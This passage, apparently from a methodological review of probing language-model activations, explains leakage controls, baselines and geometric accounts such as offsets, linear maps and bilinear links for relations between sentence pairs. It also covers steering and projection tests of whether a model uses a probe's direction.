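A one-sided baseline can score at chance even though the full probe benefits greatly from familiar words. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) trained probes on frozen BERT vectors to recognise pairs such as "skyscraper" and "building". They made each negative example by replacing the general term with a wrong one of a similar kind, so "robin" might appear with "insect" instead of "bird". The probe had a hidden layer and received both vectors, their difference and their product.

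| Input | General terms seen in training | No test words seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| General term only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Both words, vectors without context | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Both words, BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |

The specific terms in the test pairs were new in both settings. The general term alone could not distinguish true pairs from false ones because it appeared equally often in each. Yet the full probe's accuracy fell by 34 points when the general terms were new too.

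The probe probably learned a separate rule for each familiar category, such as which vectors go with "bird". These rules reflect information in BERT, since they worked on new birds, but they aren't a general representation of "is a kind of". A linear difference probe couldn't learn them because it can't treat the first word differently depending on the second.

The 58.5% result is weaker evidence that BERT lacks a general representation. The dataset covers only nine general terms, so the probe had very few terms from which to learn a rule that applies to new ones.

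### Items shared between training and test

In ranking tasks, shared sentences can give a difference probe perfect accuracy on a meaningless ranking. For any three sentences,

$$h_C-h_A = (h_C-h_B)+(h_B-h_A)$$

Suppose the training set contains the pairs A–B and B–C, and a probe without an intercept ranks both correctly. Its score for A–C is the sum of the two training scores, so it must rank that pair correctly as well.

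With 100 sentences, there are 4,950 pairs, but the 99 pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the order of all the others. If the sentence vectors have 4,096 entries and are linearly independent, a probe can fit those 99 pairs for any ranking, including a random one, and will then be right on the remaining 4,851. Random vectors would do just as well, so they are a good test for this leak.

Categories produce a similar leak. A classifier might infer that a cat is an animal from training pairs that link "cat" to "mammal" and "mammal" to "animal". Removing every training pair that contains a test word prevents this. Tests of transitivity have a different problem if the data also link "cat" directly to "animal", because the probe can then learn the pattern from examples instead of inferring it. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* therefore calls for a dataset without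 such links.

Training data also leaks into the test set when the test set contains swapped copies of training pairs. This mistake was behind the accuracy that Kirin withdrew. A difference probe without an intercept is exactly as accurate on those copies as on the original pairs, often close to 100%.

The solution is to split the sentences into training and test sets before forming pairs, but any pair that mixes the two sets must then be discarded. When Levy and colleagues split words this way, they lost about half of each dataset. Roller and Erk instead divided the first words into 20 groups. They tested on the pairs from each group in turn, so that every pair was tested once, and trained on all pairs that shared no word with the test pairs. They also found that results could vary considerably between random splits, so a single split isn't enough.

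The validation pairs, which are used to choose the layer or the strength of the penalty, need the same separation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) found that when validation pairs share words with the training pairs, tuning favours memorisation and lowers performance on new words.

### Length, overlap and position

Subtracting one sentence vector from the other preserves information about differences in length and about negation words that appear in only one of the sentences. Length is a useful cue for entailment because leaving out details often produces an entailed sentence. For example, "Ann bought a red bicycle" entails the shorter "Ann bought a bicycle".

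A linear probe on the signed difference between two separately encoded sentences can't compute how many words they share, because that number doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. Absolute differences and products can reveal it, and if the sentences are encoded together, the model may count the shared words itself.

Position becomes a cue when both texts come from the same document. In 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, McGovern and colleagues ranked phrases by how closely they parallel a given phrase in structure and meaning. The incorrect candidates could come from anywhere in the same sermon, which controls for topic but not for position, because parallel phrases tend to be close together. The scores below are mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

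| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.889 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.915 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.928 |
| Distance in the text only | 0.984 |
| Distance and activations | 0.985 |

The activations came from Llama 3.2 1B, which had processed each sermon whole, so they could reflect each phrase's position in the sermon. The two trained probes received both vectors, their absolute difference and their product. Using the signed difference alone wouldn't have removed the distance cue, because subtracting one phrase's position from the other's gives the distance between them.

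The result means that a score of 0.93 is little evidence that the model represents parallelism, though it doesn't prove that the probes relied on distance. A better test would draw the incorrect candidates from the same distances as the correct ones.

The distance cue also weakens the study's claim that models encode more information than their answers show. A probe on the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.93, while the model scored only 0.18 when prompted to rate the phrases. But the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove positional cues, so the probe may have had useful information that the prompted model lacked.

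*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control for position. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained new probes on them. These control probes could still learn that earlier vectors succeed more often, but not which vectors succeed at a given position.

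All 50 original probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC gap of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher with sentence pairs could build a comparable control by shuffling labels among pairs with similar differences in length, or with equal overlap or distance.

### Information already in the input

A probe can also succeed because the input contains the answer in an easily readable form. Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, studied a transformer that predicts missing values in databases with several linked tables. They trained linear probes to recover properties such as which table a value belongs to and how many links its row has. On a model with random weights, the probes scored at or near their maximum. Training the model never raised the scores by as much as 0.014,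 and it lowered them for two of the four trained models.

Dubey and colleagues give two reasons. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so information from the input can survive to the last layer even if the model never uses it. Some of the properties also follow directly from the table of links that the model receives. Yet the models differed in how they used the links, which the probes did not detect. Scrambling the links increased one trained model's prediction error by 83.6%, compared with 4.9% for the untrained model. Dubey and colleagues recommend probing for something that the model has to compute from several linked rows.

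An untrained language model is a similar baseline for sentences. If each word has its own random vector, the average over a sentence still carries information about which words it contains. A difference probe could learn that "boiling" goes with hotter sentences and "tepid" with cooler ones. To test whether the probe has learned more than these word associations, the researcher can keep some temperature words out of the training set. Training a language model tends to place "scalding" near "boiling", which random vectors would do only by chance.

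Another check is to train a classifier on the text itself. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four language models to predict what a user's request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record. They also trained other classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, using word counts, short sequences of words and characters, or vectors from a separate text model.

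They then tested all the classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording. One is about a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request contains the answer. The probes beat the best text-based classifier by 19.6 to 23.6 percentage points, so the probes weren't relying only on obvious keywords. For entailment, a comparable test could include sentence pairs that share almost all their words but lack entailment, and pairs in which the entailed sentence is longer than the one that entails it.

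### What a control task can show

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how much linear probes for parts of speech can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random part of speech. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
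| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the random one. Restricting the linear probe to rank 10 reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy.

For sentence pairs, a researcher could put all the sentences in a random order and label each pair by which sentence comes first. The probe's accuracy on new pairs of sentences seen in training then shows how much it can gain by memorising. On pairs of unseen sentences, its accuracy can only be at chance, because a random order has no pattern to generalise. The control task is therefore most useful when the training and test pairs have to share sentences.

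High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests. A probe that relies entirely on length would also look highly selective, because random labels don't correlate with length.

Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look less selective than ordinary probes, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a score on random labels depends only on the probe, since such labels are easier to learn from a model that clearly represents word identity.

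### A protocol

The controls below apply to separately encoded sentences. The researcher should run each baseline on the same split as the main probe and tune its penalty separately.

| Control | Procedure | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No shared items | Keep each sentence, its near-copies and others from the same source in only one of the training, validation and test sets | A large drop compared with a random split of pairs points to memorised items |
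| Both orders | Test every pair in both orders, and keep both copies in the same set | If the predictions favour one slot, some of the accuracy may come from the order of the sentences |
| One-sided baselines | Train one probe on $h_1$ alone and another on $h_2$ alone | If either matches the full probe on recognising a relation, the task doesn't require a comparison |
| Mismatched pairs | Recombine the members of true test pairs and check that the new pairs are false | If the probe accepts as many of these as true pairs, it detects typical members |
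| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels before adding reversed copies, then train a new probe | Accuracy clearly above chance points to a leak between the training and test sets |
| Random vectors | Give each sentence its own fixed random vector | Accuracy above chance means that the identity of the sentences reveals some labels |
| Untrained model | Extract activations from the same architecture with random weights | A score equal to the trained model's means that the input and architecture are enough |
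| Bag of words | Train on differences in word counts, and separately on length and overlap | A score equal to the probe's means that surface wording could explain the result |
| New topic | Train on drinks and soups, for example, and test on metals | A large drop suggests that the probe learned a direction specific to the topic |

The one-sided baseline needs a different reading when the task is to predict direction. Suppose the researcher draws two sentences at random and the probe knows exactly how hot one of them is. If that sentence is hotter than a share $u$ of all sentences, the best guess is right with probability $u$ or $1-u$, whichever is larger. With all values of $u$ equally likely, the average accuracy is

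$$\int_0^1 \max(u,\,1-u)\,du = \frac34$$

A one-sided accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with a real scale of heat, and the difference probe should do better because it can use both positions. Matching the sentences closely in heat lowers the one-sided score but also makes the comparison harder. Mismatched pairs are also of limited use here, because a new pair of sentences about temperature still has a correct order, so the researcher has to relabel these pairs instead of treating them all as false.

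Some controls give the same result for certain probes regardless of what the probes have learned. A difference probe without an intercept always reverses its prediction when the sentences swap places, so testing both orders doesn't show whether it has learned the relation. A linear probe trained to recognise a relation will give mismatched pairs the same average score as true ones, however well the model represents the relation. To find out whether the activations contain information that these probes miss, the researcher has to repeat the test with products of the two sentences' activations or a low-rank bilinear probe, and apply the same controls to the new probe.

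## How a model might store the relation

Suppose a difference probe can pick which of two sentences describes the hotter thing, on new pairs, and passes every control. The activations then carry information about the relation, but very different arrangements of the vectors would give the same accuracy. The model might encode a temperature for each sentence and nothing about pairs. Alternatively, the vectors for the two sentences might differ by the same offset in every pair, or be related by a matrix.

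### Why accuracy cannot choose

A difference probe classifies a pair correctly whenever $w\cdot d$ has the right sign. In this invented example, the probe has weights $w=(1,0,0,0)$ and the second sentence is the hotter one in all four pairs.

| Pair | Difference vector | Score | Cosine with pair A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | (1, 0, 5, 0) | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | (1, 0, 0, 5) | 1 | 0.04 |
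| D | (1, −3, 4, 0) | 1 | −0.54 |

The probe is right every time, although A, B and C are almost perpendicular to one another and D points partly away from A. Only 1/26 of each vector's squared length, about 4%, lies along the direction the probe uses. Training would find weights close to this probe's given many pairs whose other coordinates vary in both directions.

If all four differences were exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), the scores would be the same, but the relation would be a constant offset. The accuracy is 100% in both cases, so the researcher has to look at the vectors to tell the cases apart.

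### A property of each sentence

The simplest account is that each sentence's vector encodes the temperature of the thing described, and the subtraction and the probe make the comparison. A linear probe on the difference between two separately encoded sentences always compares their positions on one scale, so this account requires no further assumption about how the model handles pairs.

This hypothesis predicts that the score grows with the real temperature gap. The score should be larger for a pair of sentences about 90 and 20 degrees than for a pair about 70 and 60 degrees. The researcher can check this by plotting $w\cdot h$ against the stated temperature for new sentences. Checking that scores add up along a chain of sentences is not enough, because the scores of any linear probe on differences add up this way.

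A cruder feature that only separates hot things from cold things would also give good accuracy on pairs that are far apart in temperature. It would fail on pairs in which both things are hot, so those pairs need a separate test.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) work out how a model could store facts this way. Each person's vector is a sum of attribute vectors, such as one for birthplace and one for occupation, and a small network selects the attribute that the question is about. They prove that a one-layer transformer can hold $R$ facts about each of $N$ people with vectors of length $6R\log N+1$, so the length grows only logarithmically with the number of people.

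Small transformers trained on artificial facts learned a similar solution. When the researchers froze the network and gave it suitable vectors for a new set of facts, it answered correctly without retraining. In this setting, the vectors stored the facts, and the network was a general-purpose mechanism for selecting among them.

### A constant offset

If a relation adds the same vector $v$ to every first member, then $h_2=h_1+v$ and the cosine between any two differences is 1. Most of the relations discussed so far can't satisfy this exactly.

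- For a symmetric relation such as paraphrase, adding $v$ twice has to lead back to the first sentence, so $v=0$.
- For a transitive relation such as "hotter than", the step from A to C is $v$ if taken directly and $2v$ if taken through B, so again $v=0$.
- If two sentences have the same partner, they must have identical vectors. "Ann bought a red bicycle" and "Ann bought an old bicycle" both entail "Ann bought a bicycle", so an exact offset would erase the difference between red and old.

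An exact offset is possible for one-to-one relations, such as the one between a sentence and its past-tense version.

In a looser version of the account, each difference is $v$ plus a remainder that varies from pair to pair. This version is much harder to distinguish from a graded property, since both give every difference a component along one direction. However, an offset makes that component about equally large in every related pair, whereas a graded property makes it larger when the two sentences differ more in that property.

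### A linear map from one member to the other

A more flexible possibility is that a matrix turns the first vector into the second:

$$h_2 \approx W h_1 + b \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad d \approx (W-I)\,h_1 + b$$

The difference then depends on the first member, and a constant offset is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix $I$. Unlike an offset, a map can send many first members to the same second member, as when "is in the country of" links many cities to one country. But it gives each first member only one second member, so it can't represent "hotter than", which links a sentence about tepid soup to many others.

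Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such maps describe how models recall facts. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a model should continue with "trumpet". They took the vector $s$ at the last token of "Miles Davis" in an intermediate layer, and the vector $o$ at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model predicts the next word. The computation that leads from $s$ to $o$ is highly non-linear. They approximated it with its Jacobian $J$, the matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of $o$ changes with each entry of $s$, averaged over eight examples of the relation:

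$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\,(o_i-J_i s_i)$$

They call this a linear relational embedding. The factor $\beta$ corrects for the average Jacobian, which underestimates how much $o$ changes between subjects. The best value of $\beta$ for the model GPT-J was 2.25.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. The map was faithful for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. It did very badly on some others, such as the chief executives of companies, where no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness even though GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. A model can evidently answer correctly about a relation without storing it in a form that a simple linear method would detect.

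Their comparison included a translation baseline, $o\approx s+b$, where $b$ is the average of $o-s$. It was less faithful than the linear map in every category of relation. This is evidence against a constant offset, but not direct evidence about difference vectors, because $s$ and $o$ come from different layers.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, dropped the constant $b$ instead and reached 90% faithfulness on relations between word forms with the matrix alone. Offsets in older word vectors worked best for these same relations, so even a tight cluster of differences doesn't show that a transformer computes the relation by adding a vector.

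Two later results suggest that a faithful map often reads out a property that the first member's vector already contains, so a faithful map may not mean that the model stores the relation as a map.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, predicted faithfulness from Jacobians computed without the relation. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. The researchers computed the Jacobians with a neutral prompt, a name followed by "is known for", and applied them to each subject's vector to rank words by how available the vector made them. They then looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, which rose to 0.78 after controlling for how common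 the answers were and how many subjects shared each answer.

Some of the faithfulness scores have little to do with the relation, because only the first token of an answer counts. For 54 of 91 people, the model began the name of their university with "University", so a map that produces this word for everybody would score fairly high without identifying any university.

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applies each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations. It finds that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations, rather than each extracting a distinct relation.

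For whole sentences, the closest follow-up is by Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B questions about sentences, such as whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense. They then trained a linear classifier to reproduce the model's probabilities for each answer from the vector of the sentence alone, without the question. These are the F1 scores for agreement with the model's own answers in the middle layers:

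| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Which language is it in? | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Is it subjective? | 0.88 | 0.50 |

For tense and truth, agreement was 0.90 or higher in both models. Gemma gave almost the same answer to every sentence about subjectivity, so there was little variation to predict. The method based on Jacobians came close to these results only for truth, which suggests that a poor linear relational embedding can result from a poor approximation rather than missing information. Asking the question about language in Italian instead of English lowered Llama's agreement by 6.7 points.

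Valer and colleagues call this relational linearity, but the relation they study is between a sentence and a one-word answer. Their results support the view that sentence vectors carry many properties before anyone asks about them. They did not test whether a map can take one sentence's vector to another's.

### A bilinear link

A matrix can also score the two members as a pair instead of predicting one from the other. The bilinear form $h_1^\top M h_2$ only has to give the true partner a higher score than the other candidates, whereas a linear map has to approximate the whole second vector, including details unrelated to the relation.

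In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) fitted all three forms to the same models. They studied the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is the parent of B" fails to infer that B is the child of A. They trained small transformers from scratch on text about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The text stated who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister, but for half of the families it left out the father and mother relations, which the models had to infer from the other facts.

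The researchers trained 27 models with different random seeds and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All learned the training facts perfectly. Models trained with weak decay failed on the missing parents, while some trained with stronger decay reached almost perfect accuracy. The researchers then trained probes on the vectors of people's names and tested them on people from other families. The table gives the results for a model that did not show the reversal curse.

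| Probe | Form | Weights per relation | Accuracy in layers 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translational | $h_1+v\approx h_2$ | 896 | Near or below 1/3 |
| Linear map | $o\approx Wh_1+b$ | 803,712 | Near or below 1/3 |
| Bilinear | $h_1^\top M h_2$ | 802,816 | Peaks above 95% |

A probe that used the family and the type of relative, but not the first person, would score 1/3. Each family has three husbands, for example, so the probe could only choose among them at random.

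A bilinear probe is flexible enough to learn a lot by itself. But that flexibility can't explain the 95% score, because the same kind of probe scored low in every layer of a model with the reversal curse.

The matrices also behaved like relations. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a working matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father", since a mother's husband is the father in these families. Neither an offset nor a property of individual people predicts the result for "father".

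Translation worked only for husbands and wives. It could hardly have worked in any model for the four relations between parents and children, because each couple has a son and a daughter, and an exact offset for "father" would require brother and sister to have the same vector. But translation also failed for brothers and sisters, who pair off one to one, so the structure of the families doesn't explain all the failures.

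The comparison put the linear map at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues trained the bilinear probe directly on labelled pairs from one layer, but they followed Hernandez and colleagues in estimating the linear map from Jacobians and using it to predict a last-layer vector. A linear map fitted to pairs of vectors from the same layer might have done better. The larger uncertainty is whether models trained on ordinary text store relations in this way, which the study didn't test.

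A difference probe could succeed even if the model stores the relation as a bilinear link, because the vectors might also contain each person's sex and generation. The probe could then identify which of two people is the father, but it would also classify any older man as the father of any child. If the model does store a bilinear link, a bilinear probe should be much better than the difference probe at identifying the right man in families that neither probe was trained on.

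### Matching arrangements without a shared direction

The vectors for two topics can be arranged in the same way without sharing any direction. Suppose the vectors for states of water trace a curve in coordinates 1 and 2, and the vectors for temperatures trace an identical curve in coordinates 3 and 4. All the angles within the first curve match those within the second, but the difference vector between icy and boiling water is perpendicular to the one between 1 °C and 100 °C.

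In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. For each concept, such as "boiling water" or "100 °C", they averaged activations over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that don't. They then took 49 differences between water concepts, always from colder to warmer, and the 49 matching differences between temperatures.

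Within each topic, they measured the cosine distance between every pair of difference vectors, which gives 1,176 distances per topic. They then computed the rank correlation between the two topics' lists of distances, so they never compared a water vector directly with a temperature vector. To estimate the chance level, they randomly reassigned the water words to the wrong temperatures and repeated the calculation.

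| Layer | Mean cosine between matching differences | Correlation of the two patterns | Mean correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.013 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The chance level is well above zero because two differences that share a concept are similar whatever their labels. In layer 10, 95% of the random assignments gave a correlation below 0.41, so 0.62 is far above the chance range. OLMo and Qwen models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

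The low cosines don't rule out a shared "warmer" direction in the middle layers. Individual differences contain a lot besides temperature, which pulls down the cosine between any two of them. In layer 10, the mean cosine was only 0.16 even within the water concepts and 0.24 within the temperatures. If differences that don't match each other align across topics as well as matching ones do, the cosine between the two topics' average directions is roughly

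$$\frac{0.07}{\sqrt{0.16\times 0.24}} \approx 0.36$$

That would be a modest but real overlap. The first layers are better evidence for the account, because the patterns match there while the cosine between matching differences is about zero.

Cowley and colleagues suggest that models arrange related topics alike so that comparing them later takes little computation. Another, less interesting explanation is that if a model orders water concepts by temperature and numbers by size, the two patterns will resemble each other even if nothing in training pushed them to match. Results on metaphors are harder to explain this way, since most of the concepts have no natural order. The arrangement of words about war, such as "attack" and "retreat", matched that of words about argument, such as "criticise" and "back down", in all three models. The match between food and ideas was fragile, and in layer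 10 of Gemma it lost significance after a single pair of concepts was removed. Among five professions, only two of the ten pairings matched better than chance.

This account predicts that a difference probe will classify new pairs from the training topic accurately but pairs from the other topic poorly, even though rotating the probe's weights would make it work on that topic.

### Slots built from the context

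When both sentences are in one prompt, the relation may exist only in that context. In one example text from *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The model learned nothing about Berlin in training that connects the city to Jose.

They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so Berlin belongs to person 2 and relation 2. They then used a form of linear regression to predict both numbers from the activation vector at each city's name. In layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. Plotted along the two main directions, the cities formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. The cities formed a similar grid in Qwen3 8B.

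The model seems to rely on this grid to answer questions. Disturbing the vectors along these directions sharply lowered its accuracy, but disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

A grid produces a nearly constant offset. Subtracting Austin from Berlin gives one step along the relation axis, and so does subtracting Phoenix from Perm. A difference probe could therefore learn to tell a home from a birthplace, and it would work on new people and cities.

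Two experiments would show whether the probe relies on this numbering. In the first, the researcher runs each city's sentence through the model without the rest of the text. The model then has no sequence of people and relations to number, so the probe should fail or at least get much worse. In the second, the text mentions homes before birthplaces, which changes the numbering and should reverse the step. A probe based on something about the meaning of "home" would give the same result in either order.

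### Geometric tests

Three measurements on the same activations distinguish most of these accounts: the cosine between difference vectors, a probe's accuracy on a topic absent from its training data, and how well the first vector predicts the second. The table gives the expected results for related pairs.

| Account | Cosine between differences | Probe on a new topic | Second vector from the first |
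|---|---|---|---|
| Property of each sentence | Any value above zero on average | Works if the topics share the direction | Poor if many partners are possible |
| Constant offset | Close to 1 | Works | Adding the average difference is enough |
| Linear map | Depends on how similar the first members are | Works if the map's constant part dominates | Good, but only with a fitted matrix |
| Bilinear link | Can be near zero | Works only for cues in single sentences | Good enough to pick out the partner |
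| Matching arrangements | Moderate within a topic, near zero between topics | Fails until retrained | Depends on the relation |
| Slots built from the context | High within the few directions of the grid | Works if the order of mention stays the same | Poor if the sentences stand alone |

Even with random sentence vectors, two differences that start from the same sentence have a cosine of about 0.5, because they share one of their two vectors. The researcher should therefore average the cosines only over pairs of differences that have no sentence in common.

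Almost any formula will predict a second vector that looks close to the right one, because activation vectors share a large average and the sentences in a well-matched pair share a topic. A useful test is to rank the true partner against other sentences on the same topic, using four predictions: the average second vector, $h_1$ unchanged, $h_1+v$, and $Wh_1+b$. If $h_1+v$ does better than $h_1$, that supports an offset, and if $Wh_1+b$ does better still, that supports a map. Fitting $W$ requires the same precautions against memorisation as fitting a bilinear probe.

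Transfer to a new topic is the most practical of the three, but partial success is hard to interpret. Suppose a probe classifies 98% of pairs correctly in the topic it was trained on, and the new topic has an equally strong signal along a different direction. If the noise is normal and equally large in all directions, the probe's accuracy on the new topic is $\Phi(2\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions.

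| Cosine between the directions | Accuracy on the new topic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.07 | 56% |

An accuracy of 73% might look like decent evidence for a general relation, yet the two directions would be 73 degrees apart.

The relation between a concept and its parent in a hierarchy can be regular and still fail this test. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. It fits a separate linear map for each step of the hierarchy in each domain, inverts the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", and assigns each child to the parent whose direction fits best. The method follows *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language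 Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), in which such directions classified facts more accurately than a linear classifier trained on the activations (0.81 against 0.73 for Llama 2 7B).

Sakata and colleagues tested the maps on branches of each hierarchy that were absent from training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations, so the maps captured more than a list of parents seen in training.

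The information lay in subspaces of about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand, and each domain had its own. A map for places is therefore little help in finding where the model stores the hierarchy of organisms, much as the part–whole direction for vehicles in Llama 2 was useless for birds. But the hierarchies had a very similar structure within their separate subspaces.

A probe that fails on a new topic may therefore have missed a relation that the model represents in a different direction for that topic. To find out, the researcher can train a new probe on that topic. If it succeeds, the activations carry the information in both topics, and the researcher can use the method of Cowley and colleagues to test whether the two sets of differences form the same pattern. If it also fails, the researcher can try a bilinear probe next.

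## Whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

A probe can read information that does not affect the model's output. Later layers respond strongly to changes along some directions of the activation vector and barely at all to changes along others, but probe training does not account for this difference. A model might represent the temperature of a cup of tea because the temperature affects which words come next, yet not use that representation when someone asks which of two drinks is hotter.

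To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. Let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $z$ be the log-odds of one answer over another. A small change $\Delta$ in the activation vector $h$ changes $z$ by about $g\cdot\Delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of $z$ with respect to $h$. The table lists three common interventions. In its last row, $h'$ is the activation vector from another prompt.

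| Intervention | New activation vector | Approximate change in $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction | $h+\alpha w$ | $\alpha\,(g\cdot w)$ |
| Projecting it out | $h-(w\cdot h)\,w$ | $-(w\cdot h)(g\cdot w)$ |
| Swapping its value | $h+\big(w\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,w$ | $\big(w\cdot(h'-h)\big)(g\cdot w)$ |

All three effects are proportional to $g\cdot w$, which can be zero however accurate the probe is.

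### Adding the direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations. The researcher measures how far the answers shift as intended, and repeats the experiment with random directions, because a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models along the direction a probe had found for the answer they would give after writing out their reasoning. This flipped more answers than steering along perpendicular directions, which also had a noticeable effect.

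Steering vectors of equal length may still disrupt the model unequally. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore compare directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In one experiment, they steered three models towards "unknown" on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of questions that the models declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction.

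Steering can fail even if the model uses the feature, because the best direction for classifying isn't generally the best direction for steering. Suppose the difference vector averages $(1,0)$ when the hotter sentence comes second and $(-1,0)$ when it comes first. The second coordinate carries no information about heat on its own, but the noise in the two coordinates has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The best linear probe has weights proportional to $(1,-0.9)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. With normal noise, this probe is right 99% of the time, compared with 84% for the first coordinate alone. But a push along its weights changes the second coordinate almost as much as the first. If the model reads heat from the first coordinate, the change in the second doesn't help and may disturb something else.

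Sadeghi and Becker tested this by varying the direction gradually, from a probe that corrects for correlated noise to the plain difference between the averages of the two classes. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and the plain difference had 0.60–0.89. But on truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the plain difference did when their side effects were equal. On sentiment, the two steered the models about equally well. These results give a researcher with a difference probe reason to also try the average of the hotter-minus-cooler differences, which requires no further data.

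*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a strong effect on the output. Steering improved substantially, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets of assistant behaviours that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. A difference probe can be accurate even if these differences are nearly perpendicular to each other, so its accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering will work.

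Some of the information a probe can decode may be a by-product that steering cannot use to improve the model's answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a signal that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. The study tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and the difference between class averages, and none consistently changed the success rate.

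### Projecting the direction out

Projection sets the component along $w$ to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model relies on that component, its performance should fall. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) summarises the method as checking that the model contains the information, that removing it hurts performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and that adding it back restores performance.

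A projection may remove too little. In the example with correlated noise, projecting out the probe's direction still leaves enough information for a new probe to be right 69% of the time. The model could use what remains, so an unchanged output wouldn't show that it ignores heat. Projecting out the average difference, $(1,0)$, reduces any linear probe to chance. The 2025 paper recommends this method, called mean projection, or a related one called LEACE. The older procedure trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats, which can remove many directions and damage other information.

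Projecting out $w$ can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the label, since other features may lie partly along $w$. Random directions are a weak control because, in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so removing it does almost nothing. A fairer control is a direction that accounts for as much of the variation as $w$ but is unrelated to the label.

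### Swapping activations

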